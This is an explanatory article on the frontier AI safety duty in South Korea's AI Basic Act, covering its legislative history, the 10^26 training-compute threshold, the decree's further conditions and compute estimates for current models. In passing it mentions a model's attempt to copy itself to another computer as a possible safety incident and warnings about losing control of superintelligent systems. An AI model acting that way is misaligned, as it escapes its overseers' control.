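# Safety requirements for high-performance frontier AI in South Korea's AI Basic Act

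## What the law regulates and the terms it uses

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The government promulgated it as Act No. 20676 on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The longest chapter in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list (2026) is on promoting the AI industry, with articles on data centres, start-ups and skilled workers. A shorter chapter on ethics and trustworthiness sets out companies' duties. Many English sources call the law the AI Framework Act. "Framework" follows the Korean guidelines for legal translation, while "basic" is the more literal word, according to a translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

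Article 32 covers AI trained with the most computing power. Companies responsible for such AI must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life cycle, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, whose ministry enforces the Act.

### Four layers of rules

Article 32 leaves the amount of training that triggers the duties to a presidential decree, and the methods of compliance to a notice from the minister. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the drafts that the ministry published in September 2025, lists the resulting layers in order as the Act, the Enforcement Decree, Notices and guidelines. Each layer fills in detail that the one above leaves open.

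The Act, the Decree and any Notice the minister has issued bind companies. Guidelines are not binding, though the ministry intends them to influence what companies do. They also do not settle what the Act means, because the courts need not follow the ministry's reading, as Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University and a member of the presidential council on AI strategy, points out. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) is a sustained critique of how the ministry has used the lower layers of rules and guidance.

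The ministry had not issued the final safety Notice when the law took effect. The Act and the Decree came into force together, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary for exporters. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* dates the safety guideline to the same day. The ministry had published the Notice only as a draft, in September 2025, and was consulting on a draft again seven months after the law took effect. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a response from a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, describes Article 32 as governed at that point by the Act, the Decree and non-binding guidelines.

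During those months, the binding law on frontier safety consisted of some general duties and a test for who had to meet them. The step-by-step instructions were in a guideline, which a developer could depart from without breaking the law if it met the Act's duties in some other way.

Some layers are also easier to change than others. The government can move the compute threshold by amending the Decree, without a vote in the National Assembly, and the ministry can rewrite a guideline even more easily. Park argues that the ministry used this freedom to change the logic of the regime without changing the statute. However, he finds that the ministry changed little in the frontier safety rules, which apply to only a small group of developers.

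DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes an amendment, Act No. 21311, that the government promulgated two days before the law took effect. Among other changes, the amendment renamed the national AI committee and added a definition of training data. Some sources therefore cite the Act by the amendment's number.

### Three regulated classes

The Act sets duties for three classes of AI. It has no general licensing requirement and, unlike the European Union's AI Act, no list of forbidden uses. Most AI falls outside the three classes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes the burden on most companies as minimal.

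| Class | What brings an AI into it | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | It produces text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure of its input data | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI; label the output | 31 |
| High-impact AI | It works in a field on the Act's list and may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights | Tell users in advance; plan for risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight, keep records | 31, 33–35 |
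| High-performance AI | Its training took at least 10^26 operations, and it meets two further conditions on technology and risk | Manage risks through the whole life of the AI, respond to incidents, submit results to the minister | 32 |

The Act defines generative AI and high-impact AI but does not name the AI covered by Article 32. Writers usually call it "high-performance AI", as the law firm Cooley does in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Park uses "frontier AI", a broader term for the most capable general-purpose AI of its time. The International Trade Administration uses "large-scale advanced AI".

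The tests for "high-impact" and "high-performance" AI are very different. High-impact AI is defined by its use in fields the Act lists, including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, transport, school assessment, and decisions about hiring and loans. A small program that scores loan applications can be high-impact even if it was trained in an afternoon on one computer. The test for high-performance AI starts with how much computation was used to train it, so a very large general-purpose model can qualify without being used in any of the listed fields.

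One system can also belong to several classes. Suppose a company trains a very large language model, past the threshold, and uses it to build a tool that reads job applications, rejects or shortlists candidates by itself, and writes a letter to each. The letters make it generative AI. Hiring is on the Act's list, and an automatic rejection matters a good deal to the applicant, so the tool is also high-impact AI. If the two further conditions hold, Article 32 applies as well. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, treats this double coverage as one source of confusion in the law, because the company faces two sets of safety requirements. *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, gives a similar case from banking, in which a firm that develops its own generative AI and uses it to offer loan screening has duties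 for both generative and high-impact AI.

If a recruiter in the hiring example read every application and made the decision, the tool would probably no longer be classed as high-impact. Andrew Eichen, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that under the ministry's guidelines a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the decision. For hiring, Park's summary of the same guidance lists only fully automated systems. Article 32 would most likely still apply, because the recruiter's work doesn't change how much computation was used in training.

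### Developers, deployers and users

The Act regulates "AI business operators", meaning companies, other organisations, public bodies and individuals that do business related to AI. It also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, but exempts AI used only for national defence or security.

The two kinds of operator are developers, who make AI and provide it to others, and deployers, who offer products or services that use a developer's AI. (More literal translations are "AI development business operator" and "AI utilization business operator".) Eichen reports that, under the Decree and the guidelines, developing includes changing an existing AI in ways that significantly affect its performance, and that a company that outsources the work may still count as the developer if it has enough control over the design. One company can be both developer and deployer,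 as the maker of the hiring tool would be if it sold the tool itself.

"Deployer" has a different meaning in Europe. Park gives the example of a company that develops a hiring tool, a reseller, an employer that buys the tool, and a job applicant. Under the EU's AI Act, the employer is the deployer and has duties towards the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's guidelines, the developer and the reseller are the deployers. The employer is a "user", whom the law protects, and most of the Korean Act's duties do not extend to the applicant.

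Park thinks this reading is strained, since the Act defines a deployer as someone who provides products or services "by use of" a developer's AI, and he thinks those words fit the employer better. He may well be right about high-impact AI, where the reading determines who has to protect whom. The reading matters less for Article 32, because both Park and Eichen place the frontier safety duties on the developer. In Eichen's account, that is the company that trained the AI, and a company that receives the AI from another takes on the duties only if it substantially modifies it.

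### Models and systems

A model is the underlying technology that training produces. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface, a database or filters, to do a particular job. BSA gives the example of a single language model used in hundreds of different systems, including translation apps and chatbots. In the hiring case, the screening tool is a system that contains a language model.

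In Park's translation, Article 32 applies to an "AI system" whose cumulative training computation reaches the threshold. Park takes the Decree to cover AI systems in general, unlike California's frontier AI law, which covers general-purpose models. BSA considers it an open question whether the duties apply to systems or models. It wants the ministry to confirm that they apply to models, because the test is based on training compute and companies train models rather than systems.

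It matters in practice whether the safety duties apply to models or to systems. If they apply to the model, its developer can assess it once, whatever other firms later build on it. If they apply to systems, every product that contains the model has the same training history and might need its own assessment. Separate assessments would have some value, because some risks appear only in the finished product. For example, a language model can reject job applicants only once someone connects it to a hiring process. Placing the duties on the developer keeps the problem manageable for now, but does not specify exactly what the developer must assess.

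### Training compute and the FLOP

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The computer does all of this through additions and multiplications. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such arithmetic step on the kind of numbers computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training.

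Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for what an AI can do, partly because capability is hard to measure. Dangerous abilities can be tested only once the AI exists, and experts disagree about what the results mean. Compute can be known earlier, because a developer has to plan and pay for its chips before training begins. It can also serve as a rough guide to capability because, within a given generation of methods, models trained with more compute have tended, fairly consistently, to be more capable. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms an assessment, since they cannot afford training on that scale. Baker Botts notes that the draft guidelines of September 2025 offered several ways to calculate compute, including theoretical estimates and hardware logs.

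Cumulative training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, because better methods can produce the same ability from less training. Park objects that models now also gain much of their ability from computation they perform while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. BSA expects a working group that the ministry set up in March 2026 to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

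The threshold of 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, is a total number of operations. Article 32 refers to a cumulative amount of computation, and both Cooley and Shin & Kim give the figure as a cumulative count. Some published accounts mistakenly give it as a speed. Lee describes it as 10^26 operations per second, and a footnote defines the unit as a measure of how fast a computer calculates. Eichen also writes "per second". The two are easy to confuse because "FLOPS" is a common abbreviation for floating-point operations per second, while "FLOPs" with a small s is the plural of FLOP.

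At full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would together perform 10^20 a second and reach a total of 10^26 in about twelve days. With a tenth of the chips, the same training would take about four months and reach the same total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training more slowly. If 10^26 were a speed, in operations per second, a developer would need 100 billion of these chips running at once to reach it, so Article 32 would apply to nobody.

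## How the safety article entered the Act, 2024 to January 2025

The National Assembly had been considering general AI bills since July 2020, according to the OECD's database of national AI policies. During the 2020–2024 term, one version contained a principle that companies could launch new AI first and face regulation afterwards. Lawmakers removed the principle after civil-society groups objected, but the bill lapsed when the term ended in May 2024.

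In April 2024, the science ministry was still urging the Assembly to pass the pending bill. It did so at a meeting where its experts also reviewed the EU's AI Act, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. The meeting was part of a government effort to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

Members of the new Assembly soon filed bills of their own. Lawyers who surveyed these bills for The Legal 500, a guide to law firms, thought they differed little from the old ones. One of the new bills contained the duty that became Article 32.

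### Foreign rules and the Seoul summit

By then, the United States and the European Union had both written rules for AI models trained with the most compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of such models to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce.

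South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, following the first AI safety summit, held in Britain the previous November. In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary and which no regulator could enforce. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models across the life cycle and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

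The Korean government also made its plan for an AI safety institute official at the summit, as Yoo, Noh and colleagues recount in a paper for the Software Policy & Research Institute, a Korean public research body. They write that safety had become a concern because of inaccurate output, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and because AI researchers had warned that people might lose control of a superintelligent system.

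### The bill behind Article 32

Jeong Jeom-sig, a member of the conservative People Power Party, which then held the presidency, filed a bill on AI development and trust on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit. It was a party bill and not a private initiative. (The report of the filing in The Asia Business Daily's *The Democratic Party Proposes Party Bill to Foster Future Industries Including AI* names the wrong party in its headline.)

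Chambers' *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*, a lawyers' survey of the bills, describes the relevant clause. It applied to companies offering generative AI products or services if the cumulative compute used in training exceeded a threshold to be set by decree. These companies would have to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's life cycle, and build a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Article 32 contains the same two duties and the same kind of threshold.

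A joint opinion from October 2024, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), supports tracing the article to Jeong. In it, four civil-society groups, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and a committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, compared the eleven bills then before the Assembly. Most of the bills required companies to label generative AI, but only Jeong's added a duty to make it safe. A bill by Kim Woo-young, an opposition member, instead required reports from companies responsible for "high-risk" general-purpose models.

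| Text | Who would have duties | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong's bill, June 2024 | Providers of generative AI whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by decree | Identify, assess and mitigate risks; build a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents |
| Kim's bill, 2024 | Businesses responsible for high-risk general-purpose foundation models | Report on training data, safety evaluations and cybersecurity measures |
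| Article 32 as enacted | AI business operators, for AI systems whose training compute reaches a threshold set by decree | The two duties in Jeong's bill; submit the results to the minister |

Jeong's bill had the essentials of the safety article at the start of the new Assembly. Eight more bills went into the final law, and one of them may also have influenced the article's wording.

The party said South Korea needed an AI law quickly because AI was spreading into every industry and improving dramatically, and the whole world was paying attention to its benefits and risks. These reasons do not explain why the party wanted a separate duty for AI trained with large amounts of compute. That duty most likely came from foreign and international work in the previous months. Its compute trigger resembles the American one, and the requirement to assess risks across the life cycle is close to what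 the companies had just promised in Seoul. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), a press release on the Act's passage, cites the US order and the EU's AI Act as background to the whole law, but does not link either to Article 32.

The clause also grew broader between the bill and the Act. The four groups had argued that "generative AI" was too narrow a category, because developers can also use a general-purpose model to make predictions and decisions. They wanted safety duties for general-purpose AI above a certain standard. Article 32 goes further and covers any AI system past the compute threshold, whatever the system produces. A scientific model of proteins or the weather would meet this part of the test if it were trained with enough compute. It is unclear whether the groups' opinion caused the change.

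### From nineteen bills to one law

At the Assembly's first public hearing on the bills, in September 2024, the People Power Party prioritised promoting industry and the opposition Democratic Party prioritised safety regulation, according to the Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024). It is a little surprising, then, that the frontier safety duty came from the People Power Party. A pro-industry party may have found a duty confined to the most heavily trained AI easier to accept than rules for every company using AI, because it would not apply to most Korean firms.

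Many speakers at the hearing wanted a short law. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, recommended including only the most fundamental principles and regulating each sector separately. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG's AI research institute, proposed minimal standards that lawmakers could refine over time. Civic groups worried that the Assembly would neglect safety if it focused too much on promoting AI, and a representative of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy asked for effective enforcement measures.

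The Assembly's science committee merged nineteen bills into one. In a note from December 2024, Shin & Kim count five bills from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides. The committee approved the merged text unanimously on 26 November.

Lee Hae-min, a member of a smaller opposition party who had worked at Google, explained the compromise in The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. Lee wanted a law somewhere between the European and American approaches, and argued that regulation's main purpose should be to promote industry, just as traffic lights had allowed the car industry to grow. On this view, a safety duty belongs in an industrial law because people and investors will accept a technology more readily if it has rules. Critics could reply that the comparison fails because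 traffic lights have fixed meanings and much of the AI law still had to be written.

Article 32 seems to have attracted little attention at this stage. On the day of the committee vote, *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (Yoo, 2024), a report by the news service MLex, said the law was expected to exclude high-performance foundation models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The committee had not yet disclosed the details, and this proved wrong, at least for models above the eventual threshold. Even the ministry's press release a month later named only high-impact and generative AI as the objects of regulation, and listed the safety duty under that heading without mentioning training compute.

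The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews bills before the final vote, approved the text on 17 December. *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes disputes only over provisions other than the safety article. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the ministry's new power to investigate suspected violations, which the science committee had added while merging the bills. A culture ministry official wanted companies to disclose lists of the data used to train generative AI, but the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that the government had already settled the matter.

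The committee met two weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and three days after the Assembly impeached him. Despite the turmoil, the full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December with overwhelming support from both sides, according to Choi, who had asked for a short law in September, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. President Trump revoked the Biden order, one of the Act's foreign models, on 20 January 2025, the day before the government promulgated the Act.

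The finished law went well beyond the fundamental principles Choi had recommended. It imposes duties on transparency, safety and high-impact AI across sectors, and Choi calls it a comprehensive regulatory law. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (Yang, 2025), an article on AI in the welfare system, describes the law as a mixture of a European rights-based approach and an American industry-based one, leaning towards the American. In CSET's translation, the purpose clause combines human rights, dignity and quality of life with national competitiveness. It does not mention catastrophic risks or loss of control, the concerns that had led governments to single out frontier AI.

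### The text of Article 32

The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) translates the article's title as "Obligation to ensure artificial intelligence safety". The article has three short paragraphs.

**Paragraph 1** imposes the two duties on AI business operators, for AI systems whose cumulative training compute is at or above a standard set by presidential decree. Read literally, this could include deployers as well as developers, and Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* describes the duties as applying to operators "using" such systems. The ministry's later guidance, as explained above, places them on developers.

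The first duty is to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI life cycle. This means working out what could go wrong, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid, and estimating how likely and how serious that would be. It also means reducing the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse certain requests or by restricting who can use it. Because the duty covers the whole life cycle, a single test before release is not enough. People may find new uses for a model, or new ways around its safeguards, long after training ends.

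The paragraph does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk, and it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks remain intolerable. A developer could identify a serious danger, reduce it somewhat and release the model, and the ministry could not clearly tell from the article's text alone whether the reduction was enough.

The second duty is to set up a risk management system for monitoring and responding to AI-related safety incidents. This duty concerns the organisation as much as the model, because a company needs a way to notice that its AI has caused harm and people with the authority to act. The Act does not define a safety incident, so it is unclear whether a developer must prepare only for actual harm or also for near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to copy itself to another computer.

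Paragraph 2 requires operators to submit the results of carrying out both duties to the Minister of Science and ICT. As under the reporting rule in the American order, the government receives information but does not approve the model. Operators must report how they have set up their response system, but the paragraph does not require them to notify the minister when an incident happens or to publish the results.

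Paragraph 3 directs the minister to set out in a Notice the specific methods for carrying out the duties and the details of submitting results. The Act sets no deadline for issuing the Notice.

### Conduct abroad and the defence exemption

Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A Californian developer that sells chatbot subscriptions in Seoul therefore comes under it, even if all its staff and computers are in the United States. This matters for Article 32 because foreign companies train most of the world's largest models.

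To give the ministry someone to deal with, Article 36 requires large foreign operators with no address or office in South Korea to designate a local representative and report the choice to the ministry. The representative's tasks include submitting the results required by Article 32. Shin & Kim note that a statutory threshold decides which companies must appoint one. This threshold is separate from the compute threshold, so a foreign developer could have safety duties without having to appoint a representative.

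The second paragraph of Article 4 exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, and a decree specifies which AI qualifies. This exemption led to the sharpest exchange in the Judiciary Committee. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party said that leaving the definition to a decree amounted to excluding everything. He asked whether the authorities could use exempt AI to track lawmakers, whose locations had been tracked during the martial law crisis earlier that month. He also suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI. The minister answered that the Act was a basic law and that the Assembly could pass separate legislation on defence if necessary.

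Kim's concern was surveillance, but the exemption also limits Article 32. If the armed forces commissioned a model trained past the threshold solely for military use, its developer would not have to assess its risks under this Act or report to the science ministry. The word "only" narrows the exemption. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to the army and the public still has these duties, because defence is not the model's only use.

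### What the Assembly left to the ministry

The most important omission from Article 32 was the threshold for training compute. When the Assembly voted, nobody could tell from the Act which companies the article would cover, if any. A threshold of 10^23 operations would have included GPT-3, the language model OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations and released in 2020, and many later models, some of them Korean. Few if any models released by the end of 2024 would have met a threshold of 10^26, the figure in the American order and the one the government eventually chose.

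There is a good case for leaving such a number to a decree. Training runs had been growing quickly, and the Assembly had needed more than four years to pass its first AI law, so a threshold in the Act could have been out of date before lawmakers changed it. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, objects to the compute trigger itself and says the Act's "blunt regulatory mandates" threaten its strengths. If that criticism is right, a decree can only partly help, because it can change the number but cannot remove compute from the test.

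The case is weaker for the other omissions. The pace of technology has little to do with whether a developer must submit its results before release, every year or only once, or with what counts as a safety incident. The Assembly could have settled these points in a few lines. It did not, so a developer reading the Act in January 2025 could not have drawn up a timetable for complying with it.

Delegation also shifted the decision on how strict the law would be to the science ministry, which would both write the detailed safety rules and enforce them. The four civil-society groups had wanted an independent regulator. In October they had complained that the ministry was preoccupied with promoting the industry and had shown neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights. The detailed rules mattered to companies too. In March 2025 the Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market think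 tank in Seoul, reported that firms welcomed the support in the Act but feared that vague terms would make its regulation too broad. It noted that the United States had turned towards deregulation, and said the subordinate rules would need to balance promotion and regulation.

The ministry had planned to prepare those rules in the first half of 2025 so that companies would have time to adjust before the Act took effect in January 2026. But according to Lee, the first draft of the Enforcement Decree did not appear until 8 September 2025, which left companies about four and a half months.

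## The compute threshold and its two further conditions, September 2025 to January 2026

The draft decree of 8 September 2025 set the compute threshold that the Assembly had left open. It had 34 provisions and followed more than 70 rounds of consultation with companies, academics, civil-society groups and other ministries, according to a lawyers' summary published by Chambers (2025). Under the draft, Article 32 would apply to an AI system if its training used at least 10^26 operations and it met criteria that the minister would publish, reflecting the state of AI technology and the degree of risk. Developers could check their training compute against the threshold immediately, but could not apply the rest of the test until the minister published the criteria.

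### From the first draft to the signed decree

On 17 September the ministry added drafts of two Notices and five guidelines and began a public survey on the whole package. It had hoped to start the formal procedure in October and finish in December, but the 40-day formal consultation ran from 12 November to 22 December. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the press release that opened the consultation, kept the threshold at 10^26. Reaching it would still not be enough on its own, because further factors on technological progress and risk would also apply.

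The threshold does not seem to have been industry's main worry. BSA (2025) filed comments on the last day of the consultation and asked the ministry to suspend companies' obligations. The specific changes it highlighted concerned the rules on transparency and high-impact AI, which affect far more of its members' products than the threshold does.

After the consultation, the ministry said it would finalise the text largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The president signed it on 21 January 2026, one day before it took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) lists it as Presidential Decree No. 36053.

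| Text | Article | Training compute | What else the AI must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 8 September 2025 | 23 | At least 10^26 operations | Criteria that the minister would publish, reflecting the state of AI technology and the degree of risk |
| Consultation draft, 12 November 2025 | 23 | At least 10^26 operations | Further factors on technological progress and level of risk |
| Final Decree, 21 January 2026 | 24 | At least 10^26 operations | Use of the most advanced AI technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects |

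The compute threshold stayed the same from the first draft to the final Decree. The main change was that the Decree sets the other conditions the AI must meet, which the first draft had left to the minister.

### Why the ministry chose 10^26

In November, the ministry justified the figure by citing regulation abroad and the progress of AI technology. It pointed to an American standard of 10^26 and California's new frontier AI law, which uses the same number, and noted that the European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, a report of the ministry's briefing on 17 September, traces the figure to a US national security memorandum.

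The American precedent was weaker than this suggests. President Trump had revoked the Biden order and its 10^26 threshold almost eight months before the first Korean draft. California's law supports the ministry's choice in hindsight, but the governor did not sign it until 29 September 2025, three weeks after that draft.

The press release does not explain how technological progress led to this particular figure. The most likely reason is that a lower threshold would soon have covered many ordinary models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, had identified 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 operations. A Korean threshold at that level would have covered dozens of models from the start, unless the further conditions excluded them.

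The ministry also said that it had considered the growth of the domestic industry and preferred promotion to regulation. A high threshold fits that aim, although Korean companies would benefit mostly in the future. None of the 33 models on Epoch's list came from a Korean developer, so even a threshold of 10^25 would probably have affected only foreign companies at first. The 10^26 threshold let Korean developers train models several times larger before Article 32 could apply to them.

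### Three conditions that must all hold

BSA gives the fullest English account of the final test. Article 32 applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. **Compute:** the AI's cumulative training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations.
2. **Technology:** the developer built the AI, and someone operates it, using the "most advanced AI technology".
3. **Risk:** the AI could have a "widespread and significant impact" on people's lives, bodily safety and basic rights.

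Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) describes the same three conditions in Article 24 of the Decree, but its version of the risk condition mentions only fundamental rights. The difference may not matter much, because in its November release the ministry listed the rights to life and health among the fundamental rights a company might consider in an impact assessment.

Other accounts leave out or disregard parts of the test. Cooley, working from the consultation notice, gives only the compute threshold. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, gives the threshold and the technology condition. BSA lists all three conditions but then treats any AI past 10^26 as covered. Dropping the other conditions makes the law look simpler and stricter than it is, since a model can pass the compute threshold and still have no duties under Article 32.

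The technology condition is relative, because a model that is among the most advanced in one year may be ordinary two years later. If the condition applies as long as the model is in use, as the reference to operation suggests, an ageing model could fall outside Article 32 while millions of people still use it. This would keep the number of regulated models small without changing the threshold, but it fits awkwardly with a duty to manage risks throughout the AI's life cycle. "Technology" could also refer to the methods used to build the model rather than its rank among competitors. An older model would then stay covered as long as its methods remained current.

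The risk condition closely resembles the Act's definition of high-impact AI, which also refers to life, physical safety and fundamental rights. But high-impact AI must be used in one of the listed fields, whereas the frontier test has no such list and requires the possible effects to be widespread. A general-purpose model that could help thousands of people carry out cyberattacks seems to meet this condition even if nobody uses it in a hospital or a bank, while a weather-prediction model might not, however much computation went into it.

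Article 32 is somewhat circular because it requires a developer to identify and assess risks, yet the developer must already know something about those risks to tell whether the article applies. A preliminary assessment could solve this in most cases. It is less clear whether the developer should judge the risk before or after its own safeguards. Suppose a model can give useful instructions for making a biological weapon, and its developer trains it to refuse. If the test applies to the model with its safeguards, the developer could argue that the remaining risk is small and that it has no duty to maintain or report on those safeguards. The purpose of the article favours judging the risk before safeguards, because otherwise the most careful developers would escape the duty by doing what it requires.

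### Who decides whether the conditions hold

Under the September draft, the minister would have published criteria defining the technology and risk conditions. Neither BSA nor Shin & Kim names anyone who decides what they mean under the final Decree. In practice, the developer has to judge first, because the duties fall on it. The ministry can disagree when it enforces the Act, and a court could then overrule the ministry.

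Under the Act, a company that is unsure whether its AI is high-impact can ask the minister for formal confirmation. Under the consultation draft, the ministry would generally answer within 30 days and could extend that period once, by another 30 days. No matching procedure appears in descriptions of the frontier test. A developer can ask the ministry's support desk for the Act, which helps companies work out whether the law applies to them, but its advice offers less protection than a formal decision.

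The September arrangement would have been easier for developers to apply if the minister had published clear criteria. It would also have let the minister widen or narrow the regulated class by Notice, without amending the Decree. The conditions are harder to change now that they are in the Decree, but they are still general phrases with no measurements. In July 2026, six months after the Decree took effect, Lee's paper for the Stimson Center still called the standard for high-performance AI unclear.

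### Estimating training compute

The compute condition is the easiest of the three to check. For a language model, engineers commonly use this estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

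Consider a model with one trillion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 16.7 × 10^12 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

This model just reaches the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens falls well short:

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25

To reach 10^26, the developer of the smaller model would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The example is close to Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, whose training compute Epoch estimates at 3.8 × 10^25.

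According to Baker Botts, developers can also calculate compute from hardware logs under the draft guidelines. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's full speed, the training time and the share of that speed achieved in practice. For example, the 100,000 chips that would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed would need about 29 days at 40% of that speed. Normally only the developer and its suppliers have these records, so the ministry could not easily do the same calculation itself.

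The formula is less reliable for two common kinds of training. A **mixture-of-experts model** divides its parameters into many groups and uses only a few of them for each token, so the formula should count only the active parameters. If a model has one trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, training it on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 operations. That is a twentieth of the threshold, which a model of the same size would just reach if it used all its parameters for every token. A model's total parameter count can therefore make it seem far closer to the threshold than it is.

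**Reinforcement learning** can make the basic estimate too low. In this stage, which follows training on a fixed body of text, the model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the developer adjusts it according to how well it does. The basic estimate counts only the tokens in the original text. Suppose a trillion-parameter model trains on 13.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^25 operations. If it then writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, the writing adds about 2 × 10^25 operations. This puts the model over the threshold before counting any of the adjustments.

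Whether the model passes the threshold may depend on whether writing attempted answers counts as training. The draft Notice of August 2026 would count all training-related computation, including fine-tuning, but would let developers exclude computation that did not contribute substantially to the AI's capabilities. Computation used to write answers that the developer discards could be hard to classify under that rule.

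### Which models pass the number

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. Epoch calculates it directly when it knows a model's size and the amount of training data, or the chips used and the training time. For some other models, it infers compute from scores on standard tests. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

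| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Position against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 5 × 10^26 | Above |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Uncertain, perhaps above |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Below |

Epoch's figure for Grok 3 is more than four times the threshold, and Epoch classes it as high-precision. Epoch calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which spans the threshold. It gives no figure for several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. These models do extra computation while answering, so their test scores are a poor guide to how much computation was used to train them.

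These are mostly models from 2025, and more have probably passed 10^26 since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. It forecasts about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast covers only notable models and counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. A regulator that assessed every version or product separately would have many more to assess.

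Epoch concluded that any regulator using a fixed compute threshold would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. The Korean technology condition could avoid both outcomes by excluding older models as newer ones overtake them. That depends on how the ministry interprets "most advanced", which it has not yet decided.

There is no firm count for late 2026. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, although the compute used for frontier language models had grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have exceeded 3 × 10^27 by September 2026. Companies may have improved their models without much larger training runs, but it seems at least as likely that they trained larger models and did not disclose enough for Epoch to estimate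 the compute used.

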